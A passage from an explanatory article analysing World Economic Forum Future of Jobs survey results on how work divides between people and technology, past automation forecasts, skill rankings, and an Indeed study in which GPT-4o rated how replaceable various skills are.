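In oil and gas, the human share falls by about 10 points, so technology's share must rise by 14 to 15 points and the share of shared work must fall by 4 to 5. For example, a refinery where operators now adjust valves on a computer's advice might let the computer adjust them itself. Chemicals is also above 100%, at 113%. The Forum names financial services and electronics as the other two industries above 100%, but its chart shows both at exactly 100%, so employers there expect the amount of shared work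 to stay almost the same.

Employers' general plans also favor automation over augmentation, though less strongly. While 73% planned to speed up automation, 63% planned to "complement and augment" their workforce with new technologies, which means many must have planned both.

### Does a smaller share mean less work for people?

The World Economic Forum points out that people could do a smaller share of the work and still have as much to do as before, if the total amount of work grows. It concludes that any concern about people "running out of things to do" would be misplaced. This conclusion is too strong, because the outcome depends on how fast total work grows, which the Forum does not estimate.

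The task shares can be used to calculate how much growth would be enough, but the answer depends on how much of the shared work counts as human.

| Part of shared work counted as human | Human share at the time of the survey | Human share by 2030 | Growth in total work needed to keep human work constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 33% | 42% in five years (7.3% a year) |
| Half | 62% | 49.5% | 25% in five years (4.6% a year) |
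| All | 77% | 66% | 17% in five years (3.1% a year) |

For comparison, the Forum's report gives a forecast of 3.2% growth in the world economy in 2025. Economic output is only a rough guide to the amount of work, but at that growth rate, human work would stay constant only if nearly all shared work counted as human. With faster growth, people could end up with more to do. The task shares alone don't show whether human work will grow or shrink.

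The Forum is more worried about who will receive the income. If machines and proprietary algorithms produce more of a company's output, their owners may receive more of its earnings, and workers could receive a smaller share even while fully employed. The Forum suggests designing technology that complements people, and argues that investment and policy decisions made now will determine the outcome.

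The employers surveyed did not seem to expect this problem in their own companies. More than half expected to spend a larger share of their revenue on pay by 2030, even though they expected technology to do more of the work. Perhaps they expected to need fewer but better-paid staff, or were thinking mainly of the shortage of skilled workers.

### Earlier forecasts of automation

Employers surveyed for earlier editions expected automation to advance faster than it did. Those editions divided all work between people and machines, with no category for work done by both together.

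| Edition | Machine share at the time | Forecast | What a later edition reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022 | 34% (2023 edition) |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 | 22% mainly technology and 30% shared (2025 edition) |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 | Forecast year not yet reached |

The 2018 forecast is the easiest to check, because the 2023 edition used the same two categories and drew on a survey that began in 2022. Employers had expected a rise of 13 percentage points but reported a rise of 5. Different companies answered each survey, which could explain part of the gap, but the 2020 edition had also found little progress.

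The three categories of the 2025 edition make the 2020 forecast harder to judge, because employers answering the older question had to assign shared work to either humans or machines. If they had divided it equally, the machine share in the 2025 edition would be 22 + 15 = 37%, 10 points below the forecast of 47%. The forecast would be right only if they had counted five sixths of the shared work as done by machines.

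If employers overestimated the change to 2030 by as much as they did in 2018, technology's share would rise by 4 to 5 points instead of 12, to about 27%. But past errors may be a poor guide. Employers made the earlier forecasts before ChatGPT or just as it appeared, and AI systems have since learned to do many office tasks that employers could not have automated in 2018. Employers surveyed in 2024 had not seen the latest systems, so they could have underestimated the change.

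### How the Forum ranks skills

The Forum asked employers whether they expected the use of each of 26 skills in their key roles to increase, decrease or stay the same by 2030. It subtracted the percentage expecting a decrease from the percentage expecting an increase. AI and big data had the highest net score, at 87.

| Skill | Net score for increasing use | Employers who call it a core skill today |
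|---|---|---|
| AI and big data | +87 | 45% |
| Networks and cybersecurity | +70 | 25% |
| Technological literacy | +68 | 51% |
| Creative thinking | +66 | 57% |
| Resilience, flexibility and agility | +66 | 67% |
| Analytical thinking | +55 | 69% |
| Programming | +27 | 17% |
| Manual dexterity, endurance and precision | −24 | 14% |

The Forum calls the skills at the top of this ranking the fastest-growing, but the score measures how many employers expect growth, not how much. A skill would score 90 if 90% of employers expected to use it slightly more and none expected to use it less. It would score only 50 if half expected to use it ten times as much and the rest expected no change. The result for AI and big data therefore shows that almost all employers agree on the direction of change.

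Employers most often named analytical thinking as a core skill, meaning one that workers need today. AI and big data, the fastest-growing skill, ranked only 11th, and fewer than half of employers called it a core skill. Someone choosing what to study could easily be misled by the growth ranking alone, especially as employers also expected to use analytical thinking more.

Still, the share of employers naming AI and big data as a core skill rose by 17 percentage points from the 2023 edition, according to the World Economic Forum, so it must have been about 28% then. The release of ChatGPT is an obvious explanation, but resilience, flexibility and agility also rose by 17 points, and leadership and social influence by 22. Part of the increase for AI could therefore come from changes in the sample, or from employers choosing more skills in general.

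Like the AI category in the question about technologies, this skill category is broader than generative AI, including machine learning and data mining. Employers may have differed over whether it also included using a chatbot well, which is a very different skill from building an AI system and takes much less time to learn.

Most employers in every industry expected to use AI and big data skills more. This included all those surveyed in telecommunications and in the automotive and aerospace industry. The shares were lowest in agriculture, forestry and fishing, at 70%, and in accommodation, food and leisure, at 69%. In energy technology and utilities, 90% expected to use these skills more, although only 72% expected AI to transform their business. Some companies evidently expect to need people who understand AI even if it does not change what the company does.

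Employers did not expect AI to make skills change faster overall. In the 2020 edition, they expected 57% of workers' core skills to change within five years. This fell to 44% in 2023 and 39% in 2025. The Forum suggests that companies have become better at anticipating change because more of their staff have had training. The pandemic also made the 2020 figure unusually high. The 2025 figure is close to the 35% reported in the first edition in 2016.

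### Can AI replace these skills?

In a study included in the 2025 report, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, examined how well generative AI could replace people in using particular skills. The researchers asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, to rate itself on more than 2,800 detailed skills. For each skill, the model assessed its theoretical knowledge, its ability to solve problems using the skill, and whether the skill required physical presence or manual work. These three ratings were the basis for an overall rating of the model's capacity to replace a person.

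| Capacity to replace a person | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Very high | 0% |
| High | about 2.5% |
| Moderate | 28.5% |
| Low or very low | 69% |

The model's ratings put AI and big data among the most replaceable skill groups, along with reading, writing and mathematics, yet it was also the skill that most employers expected to use more. Both could be right, because if AI makes data analysis cheaper, companies may do much more of it and still need people to choose the questions and check the answers. But demand for specialists could grow more slowly than use of the skill, because each specialist could do more.

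A serious weakness of the method is that nobody tested whether GPT-4o could do the work. A model's ratings of its own abilities can be too high or too low. GPT-4o was trained mostly on text written before its release, so much of its training data about language models described weaker ones. The low rating for empathy, for instance, doesn't show whether people find the model's replies comforting. A better test would give the model samples of real work and ask experts to compare the results with those of experienced staff.

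The percentages also give every skill equal weight, whether millions of office workers use it all day or a few technicians use it once a month, so the 69% does not mean that 69% of work is safe from AI. Because physical presence was one of the three criteria, the result depends partly on how many manual skills were on the list.

The ratings date from August 2024, and AI has advanced a lot since. The Forum warned that the 28.5% of skills rated moderately replaceable could become more replaceable in the near future. Today's models would probably do better on skills that people use at a computer, and the finding that no skill was highly replaceable is no longer good evidence about current AI. The limits on physical work have probably changed less, because a better language model still needs a robot to lift a patient or repair a pipe.

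Indeed Hiring Lab nevertheless concluded that the research pointed to "a growing human presence in global workforces for years to come". One model's assessment of itself at one moment can't support a forecast that spans years. The Forum concluded only that generative AI has more potential to augment people's work than to replace it fully. It also estimated that automation would account for 82% of the fall in the human share of tasks. The two findings are compatible only because the task figures cover all technology, including robots, and because technology can take over many tasks without fully replacing any one skill.

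### Tasks and skills in the 2027 edition

In the World Economic Forum's 2027 edition, employers now most often name AI literacy as a core skill, followed by a category called "AI, automation and data application". AI literacy is also now the fastest-growing skill, with 82% of employers expecting to use it more by 2032.

The Forum changed its skill categories between the two editions, so these results do not continue the earlier series. The 82% is also not directly comparable with the 2025 score of 87, because it counts only the employers who expect an increase, while the 2025 score subtracts those who expected a decrease. In 2024, then, at least 87% of employers must have expected to use AI and big data more. The difference between that share and 82% could easily come from the new category, or from companies that already use AI so much that they expect no further increase.

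The move from 11th place to first among core skills is harder to explain by the new categories alone, particularly since a second AI category ranks just behind. But "AI literacy" probably covers the everyday use of AI tools, which almost any office worker might need, whereas "AI and big data" sounds like work for specialists. A company whose staff all use chatbots would more readily choose "AI literacy". Seven of the top ten core skills are still non-technical, including resilience, creativity and analytical thinking.

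Employers are divided about programming, and 24% now expect to use it less. In the 2025 edition, the share of employers expecting to use it more was 27 percentage points higher than the share expecting to use it less. AI that writes code could reduce the need for programming skills, but it could also lead companies to build more software, which would require more people who can check it.

Gibson reports that employers in the newer edition also expect to use AI in 79% of job roles, and CFi.CN gives the date as 2032. This figure counts any role in which AI has some use, so it is not comparable with the 34% of tasks that employers in the 2025 edition expected technology to do by 2030. For example, a nurse's role would count towards the 79% even if the nurse used AI only to write up notes.

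According to Gibson, employers expect AI to raise productivity in more than half of roles. If these gains occur only where companies use AI, employers may expect to use it without a productivity gain in up to 29 of every 100 roles. They might want AI in those roles for other reasons, such as safety or better service, or they might doubt that small time savings will add up to more output.
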